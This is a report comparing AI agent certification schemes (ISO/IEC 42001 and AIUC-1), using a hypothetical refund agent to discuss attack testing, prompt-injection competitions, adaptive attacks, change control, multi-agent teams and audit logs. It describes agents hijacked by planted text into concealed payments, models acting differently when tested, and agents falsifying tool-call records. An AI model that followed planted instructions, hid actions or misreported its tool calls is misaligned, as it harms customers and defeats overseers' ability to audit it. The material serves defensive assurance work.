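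AIUC-1 has less independent recognition than ISO/IEC 42001. BSI's *ISO/IEC 42001* page lists accreditations from national bodies in the UK and the Netherlands, and such bodies can assess certifiers against ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO/IEC, 2025). In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, security executive Lenny Zeltser points out that AIUC accredits its own auditors, so AIUC-1's claim to be a standard rests on AIUC's own authority.

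### How the refund agent could fail under each standard

Suppose the retailer runs a sound ISO/IEC 42001 system. Its impact assessment lists dishonest refund requests as foreseeable misuse. Staff expect five wrong refunds a month at an average of $100, or $6,000 a year, and managers accept annual losses below $20,000. The retailer tests the agent on 200 ordinary complaints, logs every refund and reviews the logs monthly. An auditor could reasonably find all of this in order.

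Then someone posts online the text of a gift message that makes the agent pay. Before the next review, 400 people use it to get refunds averaging $150 each. The retailer loses $60,000, ten times what it expected to lose in a year.

The retailer may have met every requirement and still misjudged the likelihood. The standard calls for a risk assessment process that can give "consistent, valid and comparable results", and a good auditor might have asked where the figure of five refunds came from. But no clause specifies an attack test that would have replaced the guess with a measurement. AIUC-1's quarterly attack tests probably would have found the weakness. The management system is more useful after the loss, because clause 10 requires the retailer to find and remove the cause of a failure, which might lead it to add the check for a returned parcel.

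The opposite failure can happen when a company tests its agent well but has no process for approving changes. For example, the agent might pass all its tests in October, and in November the sales team gives it a tool that grants goodwill credits. Nobody reviews what the tool can do, and the next outside test may not take place until January. In the meantime, customers may be able to persuade the agent to grant them credits, even if it still refuses them refunds.

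An AIUC-1 certificate makes the extreme version of this unlikely. The standard requires approval of certain changes and a quarterly review of how the company decides on them (E008), but its list of changes that need approval omits new tools. ISO/IEC 42001 covers more here, because clause 8 requires a new risk assessment when the company proposes or makes a significant change. The company still decides which changes are significant, and a busy sales team may not consider a $10 credit significant.

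### The case for management standards

A management standard can stay useful for years, while AIUC-1 changes every quarter. SIST's *Information technology* (2026), the Slovenian edition of a European standard, still uses the ISO text from 2023. ISACA notes that companies can follow ISO/IEC 42001 whichever model or vendor they choose, so the retailer could replace its model without changing its management system. The ISO text lasts partly because it prescribes few techniques that could go out of date, but this also means it gives engineers little to build.

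A management system can also cover every agent in a company. If the retailer has 12 agents and certifies one under AIUC-1, the other 11 are not examined for that certificate. Schellman says companies with several agents typically start with the riskiest. To identify it, the retailer has to know that all 12 exist and compare their risks. Under ISO/IEC 42001, it could require each team to register its agents and assess their risks before launch.

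The certificate may not cover the whole company, because the organisation sets the boundaries of its management system and may include only one department. Manimbo and Sigman write that the certified scope lists the AI systems and components it covers. The retailer could therefore certify the software that recommends products and leave out the refund agent. A buyer who cares about the agent should check that the scope lists it.

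Management standards can cover an agent's tools through risk assessment. ISO/IEC calls Annex A "not exhaustive" and lets companies design further controls or take them from existing sources. The retailer could copy AIUC-1's controls on tool authorisation and transaction limits into its statement of applicability, and its ISO auditor would then have concrete controls to check. This is probably the best answer to the complaint that the standard is too general for agents. But nothing forces the retailer to do this, and a company that doesn't understand prompt injection is unlikely to add controls against it.

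### The case for agent standards

An agent standard helps most when a company lacks expertise in agent security, because it turns what specialists know into requirements the company must meet even if its own staff would never have thought of them. For example, a retailer doesn't need to know how attackers plant text in its order records to benefit from a test that tries it.

Supporters of agent-specific standards sometimes exaggerate how little the older frameworks cover. Arora and Hastings write that ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST framework don't account for continuous, autonomous decision-making, but they cite no clause as evidence. The newsletter Resilient Cyber argues that such frameworks fail to address four questions: what an agent can access, what actions it can take, what happens when it makes a mistake, and who is accountable. ISO/IEC 42001 addresses accountability in clause 5 and a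 control on roles (A.3.2), and it has a control on communicating incidents (A.8.4). The newsletter is more convincing on access and actions, which the standard leaves to each company's risk assessment.

Lupo, Vo and Locke (2026), in *Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP)*, argue that scheduled audits based on documents can't keep up with agents that behave unpredictably and change quickly. They compared thirteen audit and assurance frameworks, including NIST's, and found that these relied on documents and lacked the automation and continuous monitoring that agents need. They propose breaking a claim about a system into small automated checks and continually combining the results, so that a failed check immediately weakens the claim. Their method scored well on their benchmark, but because they designed both, the score is weak evidence that the method would work better in practice.

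The criticism also applies to AIUC-1, though less strongly. If the refund agent handles 400 conversations a day, it will handle about 36,000 between quarterly tests. A yearly ISO audit leaves a gap four times as long. The retailer could narrow both gaps with continuous checks, such as comparing every refund with the warehouse's records.

Agent standards also need more upkeep because they are more detailed. Each revision can require new evidence, and a company with a dozen certified agents has to produce it for every agent the change affects. A safeguard that is sensible today, such as scanning for known attack phrases, may be nearly useless against next year's attacks but remain on the list of requirements. A company with an ISO certificate can drop such a safeguard once its risk assessment shows that the safeguard no longer helps.

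### Do the two kinds of standard complement each other?

The usual advice is for a company to have both kinds of standard. Schellman describes ISO/IEC 42001 as the foundation for the whole organisation and AIUC-1 as a rigorous examination of particular agents. Sensiba says it is practical for many companies to pursue the two in parallel. Both firms audit against both standards. Schellman was the first ANAB-accredited certifier for ISO/IEC 42001, and in February it became the first AIUC-1 auditor. Its chief executive said the firm could now offer "the most complete suite of AI certification services on the market" (Schellman, 2026). The consultancy risk3sixty, which helps companies prepare for ISO/IEC 42001, promotes a webinar on reusing ISO evidence for AIUC-1.

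These interests are a reason to check the claim, but they don't make it false. Zeltser, who writes as a security executive and has several doubts about AIUC-1, also advises buyers to look for both certificates. He reasons that one covers the agent and the other covers the management around it.

Schellman points to "significant overlap" between AIUC-1 and ISO/IEC 42001, which makes a second certificate cheaper to earn but also less valuable as an addition. AIUC-1's accountability domain covers much of the same ground as Annex A of ISO/IEC 42001, including suppliers, logs, responsibilities and incident plans. AIUC-1 mainly adds limits on tools and outside tests, while ISO/IEC 42001 adds internal audit, review by top managers and a formal assessment of effects on people and society.

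If the standards are complements, each should catch failures that the other misses. They pass this test in several cases:

- A planted gift message triggers a refund. AIUC-1's testers would probably find this, while an ISO auditor might never see it.
- The marketing department launches its own agent without telling the security team. A company-wide management system should detect this, but an AIUC-1 certificate for the refund agent has no bearing on it.
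- The refund agent gets a new tool. ISO/IEC 42001 requires a new risk assessment if the change is significant, and AIUC-1's next tests can then show whether the tool is safe.

ISO/IEC 42001 and AIUC-1 do worse on risks that are specific to the business. A retailer identifies its own risks under both ISO/IEC 42001 and AIUC-1's risk taxonomy, and the same employees may well write both lists. If they forget a type of refund fraud, the omission can pass through both audits. The two certificates then look like independent confirmation, even though both lists have the same gap. An outsider with experience of retail fraud would help more than another certificate.

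The standards also complement each other only if AIUC-1's test results are used to update the retailer's risk assessment. Suppose AIUC-1's testers attempt 50 forbidden refunds and the agent pays 15 of them, or 30%. If the retailer receives 1,000 dishonest requests a year, averaging $100, it could lose up to $30,000. The true loss is probably lower, because testers are more skilled than most customers, but it could easily exceed the $6,000 estimated in the risk assessment and might exceed the $20,000 that managers had accepted. If the security team doesn't send the test report to the compliance team, which maintains the estimate, managers will go on accepting a risk that they have misjudged.

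Companies that can afford only one certificate at first must choose between ISO/IEC 42001 and AIUC-1. Schellman suggests that those with mature governance may do better to start with ISO/IEC 42001, and those with mature technical safeguards with AIUC-1. Following this advice is probably the quickest way to a first certificate, but it postpones work on the company's weakest area. A company with dozens of agents and no list of them should start with the ISO/IEC 42001 management system, however good its engineers are. The retailer has one agent, which pays out money and reads text from strangers, so it should first have someone try to trick that agent into paying a refund.

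## How are agents tested for certification, and what does a pass show?

To certify an agent under AIUC-1, AIUC tests how the agent behaves, and an accredited auditor examines the controls around it. A pass means that one version of the agent met the standard's criteria at the time. Buyers usually want to know how often the agent will fail with real customers and how well it will resist a determined attacker, which are harder to determine.

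### From scoping to renewal

Schellman says certification takes most companies four to eight weeks. For the refund agent, it could go as follows.

| Stage | Who does it | At the retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | The company, with the auditor or AIUC | They list the agent's model, prompt, two tools, permissions and approver |
| Gap-fixing | The company, with advice | It adds a missing limit on refunds per customer |
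| Technical tests | AIUC | Testers try to get forbidden refunds and other customers' addresses |
| Operational audit | An accredited auditor | The auditor checks the $200 cap, the logs and the approval records |
| Certificate | AIUC, after it reviews the auditor's report | The certificate names the refund agent |
| Quarterly retests | AIUC | Testers attack the agent again |
| Yearly renewal | The auditor and AIUC | They reassess the controls and the agent |

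Auditors describe the preparation differently. In Schellman's account, AIUC's own team looks for gaps and helps the company close them, while Schellman acts only as an independent assessor. According to Sensiba's *AIUC-1 Certification Services*, Sensiba reviews the evidence itself, and the company deals with any gaps before the technical tests. A company should ask at the start who will advise it and who will assess it, because in Schellman's account AIUC both identifies the gaps and advises on closing them, and AIUC also has a business insuring agents.

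The technical tests cover hallucinations, prompt injection, data leaks, unsafe tool calls and harmful output. Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*, a page from the maker of a certified customer-service agent, also lists weak escalation controls among the common risks in customer service. The refund agent would have this problem if it kept arguing with an angry customer instead of handing the case to a person.

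BSI, which performs the operational audit for some companies, says it assesses governance, policies, processes and operational controls. Sensiba says the auditor must also review production code, configuration and logs. The audit can find problems that the technical tests miss. For example, an engineer might have switched off the payment service's cap. If the model refuses every forbidden refund that AIUC's testers request, the testers won't notice that the cap is off, but an auditor who reads the settings would.

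Sensiba says that before AIUC issues the certificate, companies fix the vulnerabilities that testers find. This is good for customers, but it means the certificate doesn't show how the agent did in the first round. If the refund agent paid 15 of 50 forbidden refunds in the first round and none in the second, the retailer has fixed those 15 cases but may not have fixed the weakness behind them, and a slightly different request could still get a forbidden refund.

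### What companies have reported

KPMG says its aIQ Capture platform went through more than 900 technical tests, including some for hallucinations, high-risk subjects, content safety and prompt injection. The platform interviews KPMG staff by voice and collects their expertise for use in client work, according to CFO Dive. Aisha Tahirkheli, a KPMG principal who oversees responsible AI in the firm's US operations, told CFO Dive that the tests found no critical or major vulnerabilities.

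KPMG's announcement doesn't give the number of tests in each category, the number the agent failed at first, or the score it needed to pass. It also doesn't specify whether the 900 tests were 900 different attacks or many variations on a smaller set. Tahirkheli's statement doesn't rule out minor vulnerabilities, and readers can't tell how KPMG or AIUC distinguishes minor from major ones.

An online wiki's entry on *AIUC-1* reports that agents from UiPath, which sells automation software, were tested on more than 2,000 enterprise risk scenarios in March 2026. This number is also only a count, so it doesn't show how the agents performed. Nor does it show that their test was harder than KPMG's, since one scenario may be a single question and another a long attack.

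AIUC recommends much fuller records. It told the Financial Stability Board that the evidence for a risky deployment may include test methods and conditions, acceptance criteria, limitations and results. According to Sensiba, certified companies receive the audit report and the technical results, so a buyer can ask the company for them. The results for forbidden tool calls would be more useful to the retailer's customers than the total number of tests.

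Neither AIUC nor KPMG presents the certificate as a guarantee of safety. Tahirkheli called it "evidence of rigor" that doesn't eliminate risk.

### How much can 900 clean tests show?

Suppose the refund agent passes 900 tests without a single failure. Its true failure rate could be zero, but it could also be low enough for 900 tests to miss. If each test is an independent trial with the same failure rate p, the chance of no failures in n tests is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% gives the usual 95% upper bound:

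p ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

For 900 tests, the bound is about 0.33%. If the true failure rate were higher, an agent would pass all 900 tests less than 5% of the time. At a rate of 0.33%, an agent would fail about 330 times in 100,000 similar actions. The table gives the bound for other numbers of tests.

| Independent tests without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Possible failures in 100,000 similar actions |
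|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 9,500 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3,000 |
| 900 | 0.33% | 330 |
| 2,000 | 0.15% | 150 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 1 |

The first two rows matter even for a company that runs 900 tests. If the tests are spread evenly over nine kinds of risk, each kind gets 100, and the bound for forbidden refunds alone is 3%. If the testers use 30 attacks and reword each one 30 times, the tests are not independent, because a model that resists one wording will often resist the others. In the extreme case, where all versions of an attack succeed or fail together, the 900 tests provide only as much information as 30 independent tests.

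The tests also have to detect faults. Tuan and Sanyal measured this by planting 25 known faults in agents for banking, insurance and healthcare, such as a wrong threshold for classifying late loans. They used an AI model to write sets of 30 test scenarios by four methods. On average, the sets detected 40% to 57% of the faults, depending on the method. An agent could therefore pass every scenario in such a set and still have a serious fault.

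Those figures are rough because the sets were small and an AI model judged the results. Tuan also founded the company whose platform the study evaluates, but the method he and Sanyal propose had the lowest detection rate in this experiment, so his interest probably didn't inflate the result. The retailer could run a similar check by switching off the returned-parcel rule in a test copy of its agent and seeing whether the testers notice.

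### Why attack tests aren't a sample of ordinary use

The 0.33% bound applies to future actions only if they resemble the tests. Most of the retailer's customers are honest and ask about ordinary parcels, while testers choose difficult cases. If the agent handles 36,000 conversations in a quarter and 1% of them are hostile, a 0.33% failure rate on hostile requests would mean about one wrong refund, rather than the 120 expected if that rate applied to every conversation. The retailer would learn almost nothing from the tests about mistakes with honest customers, such as a refund for a parcel that came back a day late. It could estimate those by having staff check a random sample of real conversations.

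For a determined attacker, the same 0.33% is too reassuring, because attackers can try again. An attack with a success rate of q per try succeeds at least once in k independent tries with probability:

1 − (1 − q)^k

An attack that works on average once in 1,000 tries has a 63% chance of working at least once if it is tried 1,000 times. Testers could easily miss it, because even if all 900 tests used this attack, there would be a 41% chance that none succeeded.

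If the retailer blocks an account after ten refused requests, the attacker's chance falls to about 1% per account, but an attacker with 100 accounts still gets 1,000 tries. Once an attack works, the attacker can also post the text online, and others may then succeed far more often than once in 1,000 tries.

Some models also behave differently when they detect signs of a test, so good test results may not carry over to real customers.

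### The competition to hijack 13 models

The best public evidence on how agents respond to many human attackers comes from a competition that the security company Gray Swan ran with several AI developers, CAISI and the UK government's AI Security Institute. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes such contests as a unique way to assess how secure AI systems are under attack.

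*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a three-week competition in which 464 people attacked 13 models for $40,000 in prizes. The agent used tools in 18 of the 41 scenarios, wrote code in 15 and operated a computer screen in eight. In each scenario, the attacker could fill in part of something the agent would read, such as a message, a review or a web page. The gift message in the headphones fraud is the same kind of attack.

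In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent carried out a specific harmful action and hid it from the user. Software checked whether the agent had made the forbidden tool call, and an AI judge then scored the agent's final reply on criteria such as whether it revealed the attack. Requiring concealment is realistic because a customer-service manager who reads only the agent's replies would miss an attack that the agent never mentions.

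Participants made about 272,000 attempts, and 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. Across models, the success rate ranged from 0.5% against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Tool-use scenarios, the group closest to the refund agent, had the highest rate at 4.8%, compared with 3.1% for computer use and 2.5% for coding.

Even a 0.5% success rate is high when an attacker can keep trying. If attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, an attacker would have an even chance of at least one success after about 140 attempts. Attackers in the competition also showed no sign of running out of ideas, since the number of successes against each model grew roughly in line with the number of attempts.

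Two of the findings bear directly on how certifiers should test:

- Attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on the other models, whereas none of the attacks taken from the weak Qwen3 VL model worked on Opus. A certifier whose attacks come from weak models could therefore pass a strong model too easily.
- Many successful attacks failed when the researchers ran them again on the same model. If an attack works half the time, a tester who tries it once has a 50% chance of missing it, but a tester who tries it five times has only a 3% chance.

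The percentages aren't real-world attack rates. Unlike most criminals, participants could see the whole conversation and knew which tool call they had to trigger. But they had only one turn, while a real customer can keep talking to the agent. They also attacked models in simulated settings, without the retailer's refund cap or its check for a returned parcel. Most of the models ran with extended reasoning off, and all date from 2025 or earlier.

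The paper's authors include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and models from OpenAI and Anthropic did best. Participants saw only random names for the models, which limited any bias. The paper's broad conclusion, that defences are needed outside the model, is also unflattering to the developers.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier contest that collected 1.8 million attacks on agents built on 22 models. Gray Swan has since repeated the newer competition several times. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, the latest round was in August 2026, and the competition's scenarios include unintended payments. Gray Swan is also running a public contest to attack production agent software. This contest is closer to what a certificate covers, because the software around a model can block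 an attack that the model would follow.

### Attackers who adapt

Newer studies let the attacker learn from each failure. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested seven agents on 1,024 tasks in which a web page contained planted instructions. Attacks with a fixed set of instructions succeeded on 0.5% to 4% of tasks. When the attacker could revise the instructions up to 64 times, the success rate rose to 31% against Anthropic's Sonnet 5, 65% against OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and at least 79% against each of the other five.

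The fixed test also gave a misleading ranking of the agents. Attacks succeeded 0.5% of the time against GPT-5.5, the best score, and 2.1% of the time against Sonnet 5. But once the attacker could adapt, Sonnet 5 was much harder to attack successfully than GPT-5.5. A buyer who compared two certified agents by their results on a standard list of attacks could therefore choose the less secure one.

Adapting the attack raises its success rate by more than the extra attempts alone would. If GPT-5.5 had faced 64 independent attempts at 0.5% each, the formula above would give a success rate of about 27%, less than half the rate the researchers observed. The agents did better when the attack had to change something in an application instead of just altering the answer. Sonnet 5 failed on 8% of those tasks and GPT-5.5 on 29%. A refund is a change of this kind, so these lower figures are more relevant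 to the retailer, though an 8% failure rate would still be expensive.

Resistance also depends on the attacker's budget. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), the most robust model, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, resisted 87% of attacks when the attacker could query it 150 times, but only 66% at the maximum budget. A test report that gives a resistance rate should therefore include the number of tries the testers had.

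It should also describe the attack method. The same study compares two methods against an older Gemini model with its provider's defences in place. A published attack broke two of 80 scenarios, while the researchers' own method broke six with only 25 queries. Both numbers are small, but the same agent could pass a test that uses the first method and fail one that uses the second.

Added defences don't necessarily solve the problem. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) examines agents that read web pages with deceptive pop-ups. One defence, ICD, shows the model examples of attacks and how to refuse them. Fixed attacks compromised a screen-reading agent with this defence 37% of the time, and adaptive attacks did so 70% of the time. ICD did better on login pages, where its examples show the model refusing to enter a password. A company that fixes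 only the cases its testers found could end up with the same uneven protection.

Safeguards outside the model may withstand adaptive attacks better. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) tested Progent, a tool that checks an agent's tool calls against a policy. Ordinary attacks succeeded 4.2% of the time and adaptive ones 2.6%, so adapting the attack didn't help. The paper warns that its attack may have been weak, and the test used only one model. Still, the result fits the refund agent's case, because the payment service never reads the gift message.

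### When the certified agent changes

A test result describes the agent as it was when tested. AIUC defines a material change as one "reasonably capable" of altering the risk, the effectiveness of a control, the operating envelope or an earlier conclusion about the system. The company therefore has to judge a change by its possible effects, before any harm appears. Several of the examples AIUC gave the Financial Stability Board apply to the retailer.

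| What changes | At the retailer | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
| The model or its safety settings | The AI company replaces the rented model | The full set of attacks and forbidden refunds |
| Prompts or guardrails | An editor shortens the rule on handing cases to a person | Complaints that need a person |
| Tools, permissions or limits | The refund cap rises to $2,000 | The payment checks and the approval step |
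| Memory or links to other agents | The agent starts to remember past complaints | False information planted in its memory |
| Customers or scale | The retailer opens in another country | Requests in the new language, under that country's rules |
| Threats | A working gift message appears online | That attack and variations on it |

In the last row, the certificate can go out of date because attackers have learned something, even though the retailer has changed nothing. A company that watches only its own software would miss this. The change in the first row can be just as hard to notice if the AI company updates its model without telling the retailer. The contract should require notice of updates, and the retailer should rent a fixed version of the model if it can.

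AIUC generally prefers to reassess only the affected parts, provided the company can show that the rest is unaffected. This is easy to show for a change to a limit in the payment service, which works separately from the model. It's much harder for a new model, which may behave differently in any conversation, even with the same prompt. If a change takes the agent outside its operating envelope, AIUC says the company should reconsider whether to run the agent in that form.

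Tuan and Sanyal propose a stricter rule, under which a certificate would carry a digital signature tied to the agent's code, its model version and the version of the rules used to test it. Changing any of these would invalidate the certificate, which would also expire after a set time. Their platform's proposed threshold for approval is a 95% pass rate, which no agent in their pilot reached.

The strict rule prevents a company from calling a large change minor, but a retailer that corrects a spelling mistake in its code every week would hardly ever have a valid certificate. A more practical approach, which goes further than AIUC-1, would apply the strict rule to changes in models, tools, permissions and transaction limits, and let the company record small wording changes for the next review.

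### Why certified agents don't make a certified team

Suppose the retailer adds a second agent to keep the warehouse's stock records, and each agent passes its own tests. The refund agent pays only if the records show a returned parcel. The warehouse agent sometimes marks a parcel as returned when a customer says it is on its way, which does little harm if the records are used only to plan shelf space. But when the refund agent relies on them too, a customer can get money by lying to the warehouse agent, even though neither agent does anything its own tests forbid.

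Engineers use assume-guarantee reasoning for problems like this. They verify each component on the assumption that its surroundings behave in a certain way, then show that the other components guarantee this behaviour. Here, the refund agent assumes that "returned" means a worker has scanned the parcel, but the warehouse agent does not guarantee this. The method would expose the mistake if somebody wrote the assumption down.

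Tuan and Sanyal point out that the classical method also relies on components that always respond to the same input in the same way, which AI agents don't. One alternative is to work with probabilities. If agent i keeps its guarantee in a given task with a probability of at least 1 − δ_i, then:

P(all the agents keep their guarantees) ≥ 1 − (δ_1 + δ_2 + … + δ_n)

If ten agents each fail 1% of the time, the team could fail on up to 10% of tasks. This bound holds even if their failures are related, but it covers only the listed guarantees, so it wouldn't show that the warehouse agent had the wrong guarantee.

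Tuan and Sanyal also suggest limiting a team to what every member's operating envelope allows. Applied literally, this would stop the retailer's agents from working, because one may issue refunds, the other may update stock, and neither may do both. Their third suggestion, to check the format, order and escalation rules of the messages between agents, is more practical. The retailer could require every message about a return to include the number of a warehouse scan, which ordinary code can verify. Tuan and Sanyal leave full treatment of these ideas to future work.

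Experiments show that teams can also behave worse than a single agent when their members work towards the same goal. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one project manager and eight programmers. All the agents in a team used the same Claude model. One task was to write software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The instructions set a safety goal of catching at least 95% of cases and a cost limit that made this impossible, so the agents had to choose between them.

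With Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's software than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and five points or less for the remaining two. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at three points. A good result for one agent therefore doesn't predict how a team of the same agents will do, and neither does a good result for the team on another task.

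The main cause in the sepsis task seems to have been diffusion of responsibility, in which each member leaves a problem to somebody else. Agents in teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished software, notice the danger to patients or try to fix it. When Srinivasan and colleagues controlled statistically for these three behaviours, the single agent's average advantage over the team fell from 24 points to four. The explanation was weaker for the news task, where the behaviours consistently accounted for part of the gap in only one of the models.

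Peer review and a group chat didn't reliably help, even when reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with a safety lead, an agent responsible for the whole result and able to change any part of it. Even this only partly closed the gap for one model on the news task.

Giving one agent power over everything conflicts with least privilege. The retailer could avoid this by letting a lead agent stop any refund but not issue one. An attacker who hijacked that agent could then block customers' refunds but not take money.

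Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, and their teams wrote software and consulting proposals instead of dealing with customers. Their figures therefore don't show how much worse a team of refund agents would be, but they are good evidence that a certifier has to test the team itself. If the certificates for the retailer's two agents list them separately, a buyer should assume that nobody has tested them together.

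### What quarterly retests repair

Quarterly retests address some of these problems. They can detect that a new model is easier to trick or that an engineer has accidentally undone an earlier fix. They also let testers use attacks that didn't exist three months before, but only if the testers update their methods. Passing the same 900 tests again mainly shows that an agent still resists attacks the company already knows about.

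Passing four rounds of 900 independent tests without a failure would lower the upper bound on the failure rate from 0.33% to 0.08%, but only if the agent stayed the same all year. If the retailer changed the model in June, the March tests were run on a different agent.

Quarterly retests also leave long gaps. If a harmful change is equally likely on any day of the quarter, it will stay in place for about 45 days on average before the next test. The retailer can test planned changes before release, but it needs continuous checks for unplanned ones.

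Other weaknesses remain no matter how often AIUC repeats the tests. For example, the retailer's list of risks may omit a type of fraud. The auditor still reviews settings and logs only once a year, so a missing refund cap could go unnoticed for months if the model happens to refuse every forbidden request in the tests. And if the scope covers only the refund agent, a retest won't show what happens when that agent relies on information from the warehouse agent.

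## What records must an agent leave for an auditor?

Tests cover a small part of what an agent does, so an auditor also relies on execution records, which log the agent's inputs, tool calls, permissions, approvals and resulting actions. Good records let the auditor reconstruct a single action, such as a refund, months later without trusting the agent's account of it.

### Reconstructing a disputed refund

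Suppose the retailer's finance team finds that the agent refunded $190 for headphones that never came back. The retailer asks the customer to repay it, and the customer replies that the agent approved the refund. An auditor needs to know which agent acted, for whom, with what permission, on what input, through which tool and with what result. The record below is invented, but its fields follow the list that AIUC recommended to the Financial Stability Board.

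| Question | Entry in the record |
|---|---|
| Which agent? | Refund agent 01, with the versions of its model and prompt |
| For whom? | Requested by customer account 3307; authority from the retailer's support team |
| With what permission? | A token for one refund of up to $190 on order 48213, valid from 14:02 to 14:07 |
| On what input? | The customer's question about a delivery date, and the full order record, including the gift message |
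| Through which tool? | Refund tool: order 48213, $190, original card |
| Which checks ran? | Amount below $200: passed. Original card: passed. Human approval: not required |
| With what result? | The payment service accepted the refund; the agent told the customer only the delivery date |

The customer asked about a delivery date and got a refund, so the gift message is the most likely cause. The list of checks also shows that the refund went through because no check covered whether a parcel had been returned. If the log held only the chat, the auditor would see a harmless question and no explanation for the refund.

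The agent shouldn't write this record itself, because some of OpenAI's agents falsified tool calls in the Hugging Face incident. It is safer if the ordinary code that passes on each tool call writes the entry and the payment service keeps its own record. The auditor can then compare the two. If the payment service shows 2,000 refunds in a quarter and the agent's log shows 1,988, either the log is incomplete or something else used the agent's credentials to issue the other 12.

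### Agent identity and delegated authority

The first two rows of the record depend on how the agent proves its identity. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposes a project on this at NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which builds example security systems from commercial products. The proposal starts from three older principles: identification establishes which agent is making a request, authentication proves that identity, and authorisation determines what the agent can do.

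They also want to link each agent to the user it acts for, so that a person remains accountable. This is called delegation. With the refund agent, the customer starts the request, but the authority to pay comes from the retailer. The record should therefore identify the agent, who made the request, and whose authority the agent used. If a support worker uses the same agent, the record should name that worker too.

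The project would build on existing standards, including:

- SPIFFE, which gives a running program a cryptographic identity;
- OAuth, the token system that MCP already uses;
- OpenID Connect, which adds a standard way to pass on proof of who the user is;
- SCIM, which creates, updates and removes identities across many systems.

Much of the concept paper consists of questions. Booth and colleagues ask whether an agent's identity should be permanent or last for one task, how an agent could convey the intent of its actions, and how to set least privilege when nobody can fully predict which actions it will need. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). NCCoE's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, offers a summary of the responses but still lists the project as soliciting comments. The planned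 practice guide, with worked examples, doesn't exist yet, so auditors can't test an agent against it.

The first phase also leaves out agents from untrusted outside sources, such as a customer's own shopping agent that might ask the retailer for a refund. NIST's blog post *Back to the Future* warns that a company may struggle to tell such an agent from a human, especially if the customer has given it a password. The retailer's record would then name the customer as the requester even though software wrote the request.

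### Shared logins and short-lived credentials

Many companies give software a service account, which is a login that belongs to no particular person. If the refund agent shares one with an overnight billing program and two engineers, the payment service's record of the $190 refund doesn't show which of the four issued it. The agent's own log may show whether the agent did, but an engineer who can edit that log can also shift the blame.

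Running an agent under an employee's login is arguably worse, because the record then names someone who may have done nothing. NIST says both practices undermine non-repudiation, the assurance that whoever took an action can't credibly deny it later.

A separate account for each agent helps only if nobody else can use its credentials. Many agents hold a permanent API key, a long password for one service. NIST points out that such a key doesn't prove identity, because anyone who has it can use it, and that companies often leave keys unprotected in configuration files and logs. An auditor who sees the refund agent's key in the payment record therefore can't tell from the key who used it.

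Short-lived, narrow credentials reduce both the doubt and the damage. A thief with a permanent key could take $6,000 an hour from the retailer by issuing 30 refunds at the $200 cap. A thief who steals the token in the sample record can take at most $190, and only on order 48213 within five minutes. Some tokens also require the sender to prove possession of a separate secret key, so a copied token is useless without that key. The service that issues the tokens also keeps a log, which gives the auditor a second record that the agent didn't write.

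A log can correctly attribute a refund to the agent even when the refund is fraudulent, as in the headphones fraud, which used the agent's genuine credentials. Similarly, a log entry for human approval doesn't show whether the approver read the request or accepted it by reflex. The record should therefore include what the approver saw. If the screen showed "$600 refund, meets policy" and didn't mention the missing parcel, the approval is weak evidence that anyone reviewed the claim.

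### What AIUC-1 requires a company to log

AIUC-1 covers logs in requirement E015. Its two "should" items are fairly basic, and the details an auditor would most want after a disputed refund are mainly in its two "may" items.

| Part of E015 | Status | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Activity log | Should | Details of system activity, such as inputs, processing steps, outputs and metadata |
| Storage | Should | Suitable retention periods, access controls and removal of sensitive data |
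| Full execution chain | May | Tool calls with their parameters and results, work passed to other agents, approvals, and reasoning traces where available |
| Tamper-evidence | May | Controls that reveal changed, missing or reordered records, and that an outsider can verify |

D003 fills part of the gap, because one of its "shoulds" is to monitor and log tool calls. But a company could meet both requirements without recording which approver accepted a refund or what one agent asked another to do. AIUC recommended to financial regulators that the record include these details, the permissions used and the outcome of each policy check. That recommendation is stricter than AIUC's own standard. AIUC could fix this by making a record of the full execution chain a "should" for any agent that moves money.

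The evidence can also be weak. myctrl.tools' *Log model activity*, a copy of an earlier version of E015, marks the requirement as mandatory, with evidence due every 12 months. Typical evidence is a screenshot of the code or settings that control the log. A screenshot shows that somebody switched the log on, but not that the log recorded every refund, so the comparison with the payment service's records is a much better test.

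E015 sets no minimum retention period. If the retailer deletes its logs after 30 days and a customer complains after 60, the auditor has nothing to examine. Keeping everything for years creates a privacy risk, because the logs contain customers' addresses and complaints. *Agent Audit Trail*, a proposed log format for agents, therefore stores a hash of each input and output instead of the text. A hash is a short code computed from data, and any change to the data almost certainly changes the code. An auditor can use it to check that a gift message presented later is the original, but nobody can recover the message from the hash. The retailer would still need to keep the text somewhere, with tighter access.

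The same format uses hashes to make the log tamper-evident. The hash h_i for each record r_i also covers the previous hash:

h_i = H(r_i, h_{i−1})

If an engineer changes record 500, its hash no longer matches, and neither does any later one. But an engineer who controls the whole log can recompute every hash from record 500 onwards, or delete the last 20 records. To make such tampering detectable, the retailer can send the latest hash to an outside party every hour. Any later rewrite would then conflict with a hash that the retailer can't change.

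### Should the record include the model's reasoning?
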